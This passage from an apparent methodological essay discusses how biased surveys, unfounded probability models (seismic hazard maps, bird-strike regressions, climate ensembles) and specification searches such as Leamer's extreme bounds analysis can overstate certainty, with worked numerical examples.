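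Plots at a third dose would help, because they would single out one quadratic curve. But many cubic curves would still fit, and Leamer did not believe the quadratic either. He was willing to infer only that the three yields rose. Any claim about the doses in between relies on an opinion about the shape of the curve, such as Leamer's view that it is probably smooth with a single peak.

### A quarter of a million answers

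Researchers seldom learn the true value, so they can seldom compare M with an actual error. They could in early 2021, when American surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, collected records of the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used these records to check three surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. Delphi–Facebook, run by Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 every two weeks, and the Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000 per round.

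By mid-May, Delphi–Facebook overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios–Ipsos by 4.2. The Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Delphi–Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on the published graph.

The CDC made similar checks. *Comparison of COVID-19 vaccination coverage estimates* covers Household Pulse and two panels of about 1,000 people in March, and *Sociodemographic Factors Associated with Receipt of COVID-19 Vaccination* covers a later round of Household Pulse. The table combines their figures with one week of Delphi–Facebook data from Bradley and colleagues. The Delphi–Facebook interval is calculated from the sample size and adjusted for the survey's weighting.

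| Survey and dates in 2021 | Responses | Estimate | 95% interval | CDC records | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook, 14–20 March | 249,954 | 46% | 45.8–46.2 | 35.2% | 10.8 |
| Household Pulse, 3–15 March | over 60,000 | 34.0% | 33.5–34.5 | 26.3% | 7.7 |
| Household Pulse, 28 April–10 May | 77,946 | 74.6% | 74.0–75.2 | 56.4% | 18.2 |
| Ipsos panel, 5–8 March | about 1,000 | 25.7% | 22.9–28.7 | 25.0% | 0.7 |
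| NORC panel, 11–15 March | about 1,000 | 36.0% | 32.4–39.6 | 29.3% | 6.7 |

The error for Household Pulse in May is larger here than the 14 points that Bradley and colleagues report, because they used the CDC's later, corrected records and matched them to the end of the survey round. By either measure, the error is more than 20 times the stated margin of 0.6 points. The NORC panel also missed the recorded figure, so a small sample does not guarantee accuracy, but the panel's wider interval came closer.

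The surveys' intervals depended on the assumption that, after weighting, the people who answered resembled those who did not. Only about 7% of the people invited to Household Pulse responded. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points, which accounts for part of its error. But Household Pulse was still more than ten points too high after weighting by education and race. Some other difference between people who answered and people who did not, such as their politics or their attitude to vaccines, played the same role as light in the fertilizer example.

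Bradley and colleagues use a formula by Xiao-Li Meng, one of the paper's authors, to show how little such a difference has to be. For an unweighted survey of n people from a population of N, the error is exactly

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being vaccinated and having a response on record. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. In the March week σ was 0.48, so, ignoring the weights, a correlation of 0.007 is enough to produce the error of 10.8 points. Random sampling would keep the correlation to around 0.00006. By April, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India the same survey typically had 25,000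 respondents a week but was only as accurate as a random sample of 2. A conventional survey of about 2,700 people was little better, matching a random sample of 9.

The survey's operators accepted that it overestimated vaccination but disputed that this made it nearly worthless. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of the Nature paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) explain that they designed the survey to detect trends and compare places. An error that is the same everywhere cancels out of a comparison. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately.

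This argument defends the rankings well, but the trends less well. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a simple population in which half the people are twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to answer. The survey's estimate is then 1.2 times the true rate, so it gives 18% when the true rate is 15% and 72% when the true rate is 60%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the survey overstates the rise by a fifth, even though nobody's willingness to answer has changed. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did overstate the rise. Researchers therefore have to judge M separately for each question they use the same data to answer.

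### Is M only an opinion?

One objection to adding M is that the researcher makes it up. Leamer accepts this but denies that it sets M apart. He holds that all knowledge is opinion, and that scientists call an opinion an objective fact when most of them share it. That goes too far, since the CDC's records could show the surveys to be wrong whatever pollsters believed. His argument holds without that claim, however, because a researcher who leaves M out is still judging the bias to be exactly zero. For the vaccine surveys, that judgment was badly wrong.

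Epidemiologists have developed a more disciplined way to make the judgment, called quantitative bias analysis. They break the bias down into quantities that someone could in principle measure. Suppose people who take a certain drug are 1.5 times as likely to develop an illness as people who do not, and nobody recorded who smokes. If smoking multiplies the risk by R in both groups, and the proportions of smokers are p₁ among users of the drug and p₀ among the rest, smoking inflates the ratio by

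(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

With R at 3, p₁ at 0.6 and p₀ at 0.3, the factor is 1.375, and the corrected ratio is 1.5/1.375, or 1.09, which removes most of the apparent effect. If the proportions are 0.5 and 0.4, the corrected ratio is 1.35. In the probabilistic version, the analyst gives each unknown quantity a distribution, draws thousands of combinations, corrects the estimate for each and adds the sampling error. The spread of the results corresponds to S + M, but their centre can also move. Critics can look up how common smoking is among patients who take similar drugs, instead of arguing about one number for the whole bias.

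Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, tested a closely related method on the vaccine surveys. The method predicts vaccination from age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and measures how far the respondents' average prediction differs from the whole population's. It also requires a number φ between 0 and 1, which sets the multiplier applied to this difference. At 0, the chance of responding depends on the predictions alone, and at 1 it depends on vaccination itself. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the underlying tendency to be vaccinated, the multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 2. If the correlation is 0.25, it ranges from 0.25 to 4, so poor predictors lead to wide intervals.

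The data contain no information about φ, so Andridge treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The resulting intervals were much wider than the surveys' own and contained the CDC figure in every round of both surveys. The surveys' own intervals contained it only in the first two rounds of Household Pulse. Setting φ to 0.5 gave estimates close to the truth for Delphi–Facebook but overcorrected the early rounds of Household Pulse.

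This is encouraging evidence that a rough allowance for bias can be far better than none, but the allowance depends on assumptions too. An analyst convinced that φ was near 0 would have obtained a narrow interval that missed the true value. The method also assumes that vaccination affects response in the same direction as the demographic predictions do, which was correct for the vaccine surveys. If unvaccinated people had been especially keen to answer, the correction could have moved the estimate the wrong way, and nobody would have known without the CDC's records. Andridge also applied the method to vaccine hesitancy, for which no such records exist. The intervals for Household Pulse were about 40 points wide on average.

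In a large sample, the conclusion can depend on how much bias the analyst assumes. Suppose 10,000 plots give a fertilizer effect of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.01. If the analyst sets the standard deviation of the bias at 0.1, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45 and excludes zero. At 0.15, it runs from −0.04 to 0.54 and includes zero. An analyst who dislikes a result can therefore always find a bias large enough to dismiss it. Leamer saw economists do this routinely. When data suggested that people buy more of a product as its price rises, economists blamed bias and kept the theory that people buy less.

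Stating the bias distribution before seeing the estimate limits this freedom. An analyst can also report the bias standard deviation at which the conclusion changes, which is about 0.127 for the fertilizer. Readers who think the light could plausibly have caused a larger bias than that will not be convinced that the fertilizer works. Another 10,000 plots of the same kind would raise the threshold only to slightly over 0.127.

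## Probabilities drawn from models with no tie to the process

Leamer's farmer was estimating something real, the effect of fertilizer on yield. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, raises a more basic objection in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022). He argues that many models in science and public policy produce numbers that may not correspond to anything in the world, though he exempts models that have passed empirical tests.

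### Where a probability can come from

Stark begins with how probability enters a scientific problem. Sometimes the physics is random, as quantum theory holds for radioactive decay. Sometimes a researcher creates the randomness, by drawing a random sample or tossing a coin to decide which patients receive a drug. Otherwise somebody assumes the probability, using something such as a prior distribution, an equation with a random error term, or a looser claim that events happen "as if" by chance.

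An outcome can be unpredictable without being random in this sense. A spoonful from a thoroughly stirred soup is close to a random sample. If a cook dips the spoon in without stirring or looking, the spoonful is still unpredictable, but the cook has no useful way to calculate how much its saltiness might differ from the pot's.

A rate is not a probability, because a probability depends on the method of selection and a rate does not. Suppose that one person in a group of 100 will die next year. Most people would say that each member has a 1% chance of dying. Now suppose that one person in the group is named Philip. The rate is also 1%, but it would be silly for a member to ask about the chance of being Philip. Asking about the chance of dying is just as silly if a killer plans to shoot the tallest member. The 1% is correct if the group draws lots to decide who dies.

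Stark also considers a sequence that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails forever. The share of heads in the first 100 entries is 0.5, and the textbook formula gives a 95% margin of error of 0.098. That margin is meant to measure how much the share would vary between sets of 100 independent tosses, but any 100 consecutive entries in this sequence contain exactly 50 heads, so the share does not vary. A rate estimates a probability only if the trials are random and have the same chance of success, and calculating the margin of error also requires knowing how the trials depend on one another.

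Simulation cannot supply the missing randomness. Stark borrows the statistician David Freedman's principle that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless someone has put a rabbit in. Suppose a dam will fail if some quantity x exceeds 0.9, and engineers know only that x lies between 0 and 1. A program that draws x uniformly from that range gives a 10% probability of failure, while one that draws x² uniformly gives 19%. A million runs would estimate either figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the difference between them comes entirely from the programmer's choice of distribution, which the range of x does not determine.

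A confidence interval also has no coverage if no random process generated the data, however correct the arithmetic. The interval computed from figures copied out of 25 water reports is an example. Stark uses the word "quantifauxcation" for the mistake of assigning a meaningless number to something, then concluding that the number must mean something because it is a number. A related mistake is the Type III error, which is answering the wrong question, for example by testing a statistical hypothesis that has little to do with the scientific one.

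A Bayesian could reply that an assumed probability is meaningful as a degree of belief. Stark accepts this for people betting their own money, but denies that it gives anyone else a reason to adopt the number. He compares assigning probabilities this way to estimating an object's weight by thinking hard instead of using a scale. His argument therefore shows that a model's output means no more than the assumption behind it, not that every assumed probability is meaningless.

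### From "once a century" to "1% a year"

Stark's main example is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which developed from a 1968 paper by the engineer C. Allin Cornell. Many countries use it to decide how much shaking buildings must withstand. American codes generally require a building to survive the level of shaking that its site has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years. To find that level, analysts consider every magnitude m and location x that an earthquake might have, and add up the results:

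P(shaking > a) = Σ P(earthquake of magnitude m at x) × P(shaking > a, given that earthquake)

Stark accepts this formula, which follows from the rules of probability, but he objects to how analysts obtain the probabilities they put into it.

Suppose the records for a region show five earthquakes of magnitude 8 in 500 years, or one per century. To conclude that next year has a 1% chance of such an earthquake, an analyst must assume that a chance process produced the earthquakes, that it gives every year the same probability, including future years, and that this probability equals the observed rate. Yet five events in 500 independent years are compatible with probabilities from about 0.3% to 2.3% a year.

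A 50-year figure also requires an assumption about how the years are related. These three invented processes all average one earthquake a century:

| Process | Chance of at least one earthquake in the next 50 years |
|---|---|
| An independent 1% chance each year | 39% |
| Earthquakes in pairs a few days apart, with a 0.5% chance of a pair each year | 22% |
| One earthquake exactly every 100 years | 0 if the last was under 50 years ago, otherwise 100% |

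Earthquakes cluster in time and space, so they are not independent. Analysts often remove aftershocks from the record before estimating rates, but they must still assume that the remaining earthquakes are independent.

PSHA also moves from rate to probability with magnitudes. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, a region has roughly ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 5 as above magnitude 6, and ten times as many above 6 as above 7. The law is a well-supported description of past earthquakes, but PSHA treats the magnitude of the next earthquake as a random draw from the same distribution. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, call this "a huge leap, with no sound physical basis". Cornell's brief justification was that the size and location of a future earthquake are uncertain and "shall be treated therefore as random variables".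 Stark disputes this inference by distinguishing unpredictable from random.

Mulargia and colleagues add that destructive earthquakes struck Spitak in Armenia in 1988 and Tohoku in Japan in 2011, in areas that official maps had rated relatively safe. These cases are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because if a map gives many areas a small probability of a destructive earthquake, some of them should be hit. Critics also picked these examples after the event. A fair test would count all the areas on the maps, including those that had no destructive earthquake.

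### Birds that toss coins

Wind turbines at Altamont Pass, near San Francisco, sometimes kill eagles and other birds of prey. To count the deaths, people search the ground under the turbines, usually for fragments of birds. Scavengers remove some of the remains, and a wounded bird may land far from the turbine it hit. A consultant hired by the wind farm's management analysed the counts with zero-inflated Poisson regression.

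In this model, the probability of finding k birds at a turbine is

P(0) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)

P(k) = (1 − π)e^(−λ)λ^k / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here λ is the average of an ordinary Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, and π adds extra zeros to allow for deaths that the searchers missed. If λ is 0.5 and π is 0.6, the probability of finding nothing is 0.84 and the average count is 0.2. A formula with unknown coefficients links λ to the turbine's design and location. The consultant treated those coefficients, too, as random draws from a distribution of known form.

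Stark restates this as a story about birds. Each bird that approaches a turbine tosses a biased coin, and on heads it throws itself into the blades. The bias depends on the turbine but not on the bird's species or the weather, and every bird tosses independently, even though some birds of prey fly in groups. In the story, the chance of finding a dead bird also does not depend on its size, the height of the grass or the time since the last search.

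The story is unfair in one respect. If many birds pass a turbine and each has a small chance of hitting it, the number of deaths closely follows a Poisson distribution even when the chances differ from bird to bird, provided the birds' fates are independent. But Stark is right about independence, and also about the searches. Suppose one turbine kills two birds a year on average and searchers find 10% of the bodies, while another kills 0.2 and searchers find them all. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution and searchers find or miss each body independently, the counts at the two turbines have exactly the same distribution. No analysis of the counts alone could show that one turbine is ten times as deadly. Placing marked carcasses under the turbines and checking how many the searchers find would help, because it would measure the detection rate, which the model only assumes.

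Stark calls the turbine analysis a Type III error because the consultant estimated the coefficients of an invented equation, when the public wanted to know how many birds the turbines kill. Stark makes the same complaint about studies of red cards in soccer, clinical trials and questions at academic job talks.

### The spread of an ensemble

Climate scientists often run several models and report the mean of the projections plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This range would cover about 95% of further draws if the models were a random sample from a normal population. They are not a random sample, because research groups build climate models deliberately and often share ideas and code.

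Suppose five models project warming of 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 3.9 degrees. The mean is 2.9, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.4. If the group with the middle projection then submits four near-copies of its model, the mean stays at 2.9 but the interval shrinks to between 1.9 and 3.9, even though the copies add no information about the climate.

Stark accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of this practice, citing its 2007 report and its 2010 guidance to authors. His criticism applies to any interval calculated this way, but not to every climate projection, since scientists can also judge models by their physics and by how well they have matched observations.

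Seismologists face a similar problem when they combine hazard models in a "logic tree", which gives each model a weight. Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026), in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, point out that the spread of the results measures how much the models differ from one another, not how far they are from reality. If all the models leave out the same physics, their results can be close together and all be wrong. The spread then omits the shared bias, just as the standard error in Leamer's example omitted the effect of light.

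### Forecasts that pass tests

Stark concedes that if the aim is prediction, a model's resemblance to reality matters less than whether it predicts accurately enough. A firm can use an unrealistic model of its customers if the model correctly predicts how many will respond to a marketing change. Resemblance matters when people want an explanation or want to know what an intervention would do.

Seismologists' best reply is that a hazard model is a forecast, so anyone can check its probabilities. If they are well calibrated, events with a stated probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, argue that severe tests can show whether a model reproduces a natural system's behaviour well enough for a particular use. The tester first has to specify which past and future events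 count as comparable. They think pessimists underrate this method.

Forecasters also do not need to show that earthquakes are fundamentally random. In *Probability theory and its models* (2008), a response to earlier work by Freedman and Stark, the philosopher Paul Humphreys describes Joseph Keller's analysis of a tossed coin. The coin obeys deterministic laws, but as its upward speed and spin increase, the probability of heads approaches one half under any continuous distribution of starting conditions. The result still depends on an assumption about probability, but a very weak one. Humphreys also mentions the flying bombs that hit London in the Second World War. Their pattern fitted a Poisson distribution reasonably well, although no theory of the bombs or of German tactics explained why it should.

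Nobody has an argument like Keller's for large earthquakes. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), writing with a task force of Italian hazard scientists, argue that forecasts of natural hazards can only be expressed as probabilities because of chaos and incomplete knowledge. Their argument explains why seismologists cannot predict earthquakes with certainty, but not why any particular probability is right, so support for a particular probability has to come from tests.

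Short-term earthquake forecasts have such support. In *Towards a harmonized operational earthquake forecasting model for Europe*, Han, Mizrahi and Wiemer (2025) used ETAS models, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of further earthquakes nearby. They fitted several versions to data up to 2015 and tested them on earthquakes from the next seven years. These versions forecast better than both a model with constant rates and an ETAS model fitted to worldwide data. Italy, New Zealand and the United States already issue official forecasts from time-varying models.

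These results count against Stark's sweeping claim that models of earthquakes as a random process do not lead to useful predictions. He could reply that a much simpler rule also works, one that predicts another earthquake within a certain distance and number of days after any earthquake above a certain size. Outperforming a model with constant rates shows that clustering matters, which he accepts. Comparing the models with his rule would be a harder test of whether the probabilities add anything.

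Building codes need a different kind of forecast, such as the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded at a site in 50 years. If exceedances are independent, one occurs about every 2,475 years, so nobody can test the figure at a single site. Testers can pool many sites, but one earthquake shakes all the sites around it, so nearby sites don't give independent results. Suppose a country's sites amount to 20 independent regions. If the 2% is correct, there is a 67% chance that no region will exceed its limit in 50 years. If the true figure is 4%, that chance is still 44%. Fifty years of records would therefore probably not reveal that the map had understated the danger by half. Mulargia and colleagues also argue that many test sets are too small to have any real power.

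A forecast for one region and one period is even harder to check. In *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016), the US Geological Survey reports a 72% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more before 2043. If one occurs, the likelihood ratio in favour of this forecast over a rival forecast of 50% will be only 1.44.

Zaccagnino and Sornette fitted six models of earthquake magnitudes to Southern California records from 1981–2009 and scored them on records from 2010–2025. In the scoring, they weighted each earthquake by the size of its rupture and slip, so one of magnitude 7 counts as much as a thousand of magnitude 5. When they treated the region as a whole, the most complicated model came last, with a trust score of 0.06 out of 1. When they divided the region into 144 squares, it came first with a score of 1.00, and the previous leader dropped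 from 0.99 to 0.52. They conclude that the complicated model suits some faults and not others. The reversal may also mean that a few large earthquakes dominate the scores, in which case 16 years of data are not enough to choose between the models.

Long-term maps can at least be compared with historical records of shaking. *Why Does Psha Overpredict Historically Observed Shaking Data?* (Salditch, 2023) found that the records show less shaking than PSHA predicted in most regions studied so far. The equations that convert between measures of shaking may be at fault, so the mismatch does not refute the maps, but it also does not provide the record of success needed to justify their probabilities. Stark's objection still applies to rare, severe shaking.

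### Models as ways of thinking

In *Frequentism-as-model* (2020), the statistician Christian Hennig describes a probability model as a way of thinking about a situation temporarily as if a chance process had produced it. He argues that a model doesn't have to be true, or even close to the truth, to be used. A researcher who treats observations as independent doesn't have to believe that they are, but is deciding that any dependence is irrelevant to the purpose at hand, and other people can challenge that decision.

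On this view, Stark's question "why are bird deaths random?" is easy to answer, because nobody has to claim that they are. But the consultant still has to explain why the model's simplifications do not matter. Suppose birds always die in groups of four. The average number of deaths is unaffected, but its standard error is twice what the independent model implies, so the reported interval is half as wide as it should be. An analyst who only wants a rough average might ignore the groups, but one comparing two turbine designs could not. Ignoring missed bodies would be much harder to defend, since the total number of deaths depends directly on them.

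Hennig's own example is a combined analysis of eight trials of homeopathy. The analysts treated the differences between trials as independent random draws from one distribution. Hennig notes two consequences that readers usually overlook. First, the effective sample size is eight trials, not several thousand patients. Second, the model treats any difference between classical homeopathy, which only two of the trials used, and other kinds as chance variation. A believer in classical homeopathy would therefore have little reason to accept the result. Like Stark with the birds, Hennig works out what the model implies about the world so that people can dispute it.

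Hennig's account persuasively defends using models and undermines any demand for literal randomness, but it does not restore the guarantees. Hennig says that interpreting tests and intervals as if the model were true leads to overinterpretation, and that they show only which models are compatible with the data. He allows probabilities for events that cannot be repeated, but says they are harder to justify and cannot be checked against data. His account therefore does not support an official who reads "1% a year" as a fact about a fault.

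### What to give the person who has to decide

Engineers have to decide how strong to make a new hospital before seismologists understand earthquakes, so Stark's critics can fairly ask what he would use instead of PSHA. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, warn that abandoning PSHA would have important consequences for engineering. They also argue that critics of PSHA confuse observations of earthquakes with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

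Cornell had a good practical reason for wanting probabilities. Seismologists used to give engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity, and he suspected that they chose more cautious figures for more important projects, mixing a judgment about earthquakes with one about cost and safety. Marzocchi and Montanari defend the same division of labour today, in which scientists provide the probabilities and decision-makers choose the threshold for action.

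The division of work between scientists and governments succeeds only if scientists have probabilities to provide. Otherwise, choices about the model can settle a political question without anyone noticing. Mulargia and colleagues want governments to treat earthquake protection openly as a political trade-off between uncertain costs and uncertain risks, and to take responsibility when an event exceeds the chosen limit. Stark suggests starting with a budget. A building's owners could ask how best to spend $10 million on strengthening it, rather than how to give it a 90% chance of lasting 100 years.

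This is a real alternative, but it still depends on likelihoods. Suppose the owners can afford either wall bracing, which would save $30 million in a moderate earthquake, or new foundations, which would save $200 million in a severe one. The foundations are the better choice if severe earthquakes are more than 15% as common as moderate ones. The owners do not need the absolute probability of either, but they do need a rough idea of the ratio. The method also does not determine whether the $10 million should go to this building or to a school across town.

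Another option is to keep the models but use them for diagnosis rather than projection. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the large computer models that governments use to plan power supplies. Past projections were badly wrong, for example in giving solar power a negligible role. Elder and colleagues calculate that, with 250 independent, normally distributed unknowns, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than three standard deviations from its expected value. They acknowledge that these assumptions are artificial, but the calculation shows why a central projection can be a poor guide to a complicated system.

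Elder and colleagues recommend using the models to find explanations that people can check elsewhere. For example, modelers might project that a policy of sharing investors' risk will increase wind capacity by 20–50%. The corresponding explanation is that the policy lowers interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to build. This mechanism is in the model only because someone put it there, so Freedman's principle applies to it as well. But economists can look for the effect in actual loans, whereas nobody can yet observe the capacity that a policy will produce decades from now. They say they know of no study, including their own, that follows all their recommendations. A grid operator also cannot use an explanation of why wind farms become cheaper to decide how many transmission lines to order.

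## Reporting the spread of results across many models

A researcher who cannot defend any single model can still report the results of many. Leamer proposed this in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* as an answer to hidden searches. Economists already printed tables showing how an estimate changed when they added or dropped a variable, but he objected that such tables cover almost none of the possible assumptions. He wanted researchers to take a whole set of assumptions, find every conclusion it allows, and report the range. If the range is narrow, readers who disagree about the assumptions can still accept the conclusion. If it is wide, Leamer would either suspend judgment or work harder to narrow the set of assumptions. "The mapping is the message," he wrote, meaning the mapping from assumptions to conclusions. Readers of such a report can see what other results a search might have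 produced, whichever of Leamer's six purposes it had.

### Finding the extremes

Leamer's procedure, extreme bounds analysis, starts with one coefficient of interest. The researcher sorts the explanatory variables into free variables, which stay in every version of the equation, and doubtful variables, whose coefficients the researcher thinks may be zero. The analysis then finds the largest and smallest estimates of the coefficient of interest that linear restrictions on the doubtful coefficients can produce. One such restriction drops a variable by setting its coefficient to zero. Others force two coefficients to be equal, or one to be three times the other.

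Suppose the economist with data on 100 households has recorded floor area and also how well insulated each home is. Richer households have larger and better insulated homes, so both variables have a correlation of 0.6 with income, but they have no correlation with each other. All three variables and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the full regression, the coefficient of floor area is 0.5 and that of insulation is −0.5. The economist treats both as doubtful and looks at the effect of income:

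| Regression | Estimated effect of income |
|---|---|
| With floor area and insulation | 0.40 |
| With neither | 0.40 |
| Without floor area | 0.87 |
| Without insulation | −0.07 |
| Extreme bounds | −0.17 to 0.97 |

The bounds extend beyond the estimates from all four regressions because they allow stranger restrictions. To reach 0.97, the economist has to force the coefficient on floor area to be 0.31 times the coefficient on insulation.

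Nobody would propose that restriction for its own sake, but Ericsson explains in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* why Leamer and his co-author Leonard allowed it. An economist could replace floor area with the difference between floor area and insulation. The new pair of variables would carry the same information as the old pair, but including or excluding each one would produce a different set of four regressions. Allowing every linear combination makes the bounds independent of how the economist defined the variables.

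The economist does not have to run infinitely many regressions to find the bounds. Ericsson gives a formula by Breusch that needs only two:

(b₁ + b₀)/2 ± ½√([s₁² − (σ₁²/σ₀²)s₀²] × qF)

Here b₁ and s₁ are the estimate and its standard error with all the doubtful variables included, and b₀ and s₀ are the same quantities with none of them. σ₁² and σ₀² are the estimated error variances of the two regressions, and q is the number of doubtful variables. F is the F-statistic for dropping all of them, which measures how much the fit worsens compared with what chance would produce if none of them mattered. For the households, b₁ and b₀ are both 0.40, the term in square brackets is 0.0257, and qF is 50, so the bounds are 0.40 ± 0.57.

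### Executions and murders in 1950

Leamer demonstrated the method by asking whether capital punishment deters murder, using work by his student Walter McManus. The data were the 1950 murder rates of 44 American states, 35 of which executed people. Some of the explanatory variables described punishment: the probability that a murder led to a conviction, the probability that a conviction led to an execution, the median time murderers served, and whether the state carried out executions at all. Others measured economic conditions, such as median income and unemployment, or the makeup of the population, such as the shares who were young, male, nonwhite or living in cities.

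A regression with all the variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers with different views about why people kill, each treating different variables as doubtful. Negative numbers in the table are lives saved.

| Researcher | Variables always kept | Extra murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
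| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economy | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economy | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economy and population | −17.32 to 4.10 |

Leamer analysed each set of beliefs twice, because he was unsure whether to treat the indicator for states with executions as doubtful. The right winger and the rational maximizer can report that executions deter murder however they handle the doubtful variables. The other three cannot rule out that executions increase it, perhaps by brutalising society. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data about deterrence is "too fragile to be believed". He accepted that a researcher could credibly narrow the assumptions, but did not think a credibly wide set of them would give a precise answer. He had also ignored the possibility that states adopted the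 death penalty because they had many murders.

Two of the five ranges, those of the bleeding heart and the crime-of-passion researcher, are less informative than they look. Both researchers treat the probability of execution as a doubtful variable. One of the restrictions open to them sets its effect to zero, so their ranges had to include zero whatever the data were. Of the three ranges that could have excluded zero, only the eye-for-an-eye range includes it, and it extends just 1.91 murders past it. The ordinary 95% interval from the full regression runs from about 27 lives saved to 1 life lost, which already gave readers almost the same reason for doubt.

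### What the critics established

McAleer and Pagan (1985) proved in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables. The range widens as F grows, and a large F is evidence that the doubtful variables belong in the equation. In the electricity data F is 25, so dropping both variables would clearly be a mistake, yet the large F helps make the range wide. The estimated coefficients also violate the restriction behind the upper bound of 0.97 by five standard errors.

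McAleer and Pagan concluded that the bounds provide no information that traditional methods lack. This is correct, though a summary can help readers even if they could have calculated it themselves. Their stronger objection is that extreme bounds analysis is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The murder example supports this, because the conclusion depends on which variables a researcher calls doubtful. Leamer's best defence is that his five researchers state their choices openly, whereas someone who reports only a favourite regression hides them.

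The best estimate can also be reliable when the range is wide. Ericsson constructs a case in which the variable of interest has a true effect of 1, a doubtful variable has an effect of −3, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 observations, the full regression estimates the effect of interest with a standard error of about 0.12, so the estimate is typically more than eight standard errors from zero. The extreme bounds nevertheless run from about −0.5 to 1. The result is fragile by Leamer's standard, but only because leaving out a variable that obviously matters would reverse the estimate's sign.

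A narrow range of estimates can also mislead. If every regression omits the same important variable, adding or dropping an irrelevant one barely changes the estimate, so the range is narrow. Ericsson points out that the estimates can then all be biased in the same way. The economist who had no record of floor area could run such an analysis and find a stable income effect that was 0.413 too high.

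Ehrlich and Liu, in *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis* (1999), applied the method to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education and skills. They report that this exposed inherent flaws in the method. Their own sensitivity analysis, which used economic theory to decide what could vary, supported the deterrence hypothesis on similar data.

Leamer claimed only that one dataset was too weak to establish that executions deter murder, which could be true even if they do. If a relation with strong support elsewhere turned out to be fragile by his standard, that would show that fragility is not a sign that a relation is false, but it would not contradict his claim. Relying on theory also shifts the dispute to whether the theory is right. Leamer's rational maximizer is in effect an economist who trusts the economic theory of crime, and this researcher already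 had the narrowest range of estimates in the table.

Granger and Uhlig tried to repair the method by excluding models that fit badly. As Ericsson describes it, they considered only models whose R² is high enough relative to that of the full regression. The full regression for the households has an R² of 0.40. If the economist keeps only models with at least 90% of this R², the estimates for income range more narrowly, from 0.02 to 0.78, so all are positive. At a cut-off of 85%, they range from −0.05 to 0.85, so the result is fragile again. The repair removes the absurd models, but whether the result is fragile now depends on a cut-off that the data do not determine.

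With a strict enough cut-off, the bounds also add no information beyond sampling uncertainty. If the economist allows only single restrictions that pass a 5% test, the range is 0.10 to 0.70, which lies inside the ordinary 95% interval from the full regression, 0.03 to 0.77. This always happens when the error variance is known, because imposing a restriction that the estimates violate by less than 1.96 standard errors cannot move any coefficient by more than 1.96 of its own standard errors.

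### Running every defensible analysis

Later methods cover more kinds of choice than Leamer's. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) traces multiverse analysis (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) and specification-curve analysis (Simonsohn and colleagues, 2020) to his 1983 paper. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, such as which observations to exclude, how to measure each variable and which type of regression to use, then runs every combination. Five choices with three options each produce 243 analyses. A specification curve plots the estimates in order of size, above a grid showing which options produced each one.

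These methods leave out restrictions that no researcher would choose, such as the 0.31 in the electricity example. They also show which choices matter. A specification curve for the households would have only four points, but its grid would show that the income estimate is 0.40 whether the economist keeps or drops both doubtful variables, and moves by 0.47 if only one is dropped.

The curve is not a probability distribution, because the share of negative estimates can change without any new information about income and electricity use. One of the four regressions gives a negative estimate, but this does not mean there is a 25% chance that income reduces electricity use. Suppose the economist finds five almost interchangeable measures of floor area. There are then six ways to handle floor area (one of the five measures or none) and two ways to handle insulation, which makes 12 regressions.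 The five that include floor area without insulation give negative estimates, so the share rises to 42%. If the five measures had been of insulation instead, one regression in 12 would give a negative estimate, or 8%.

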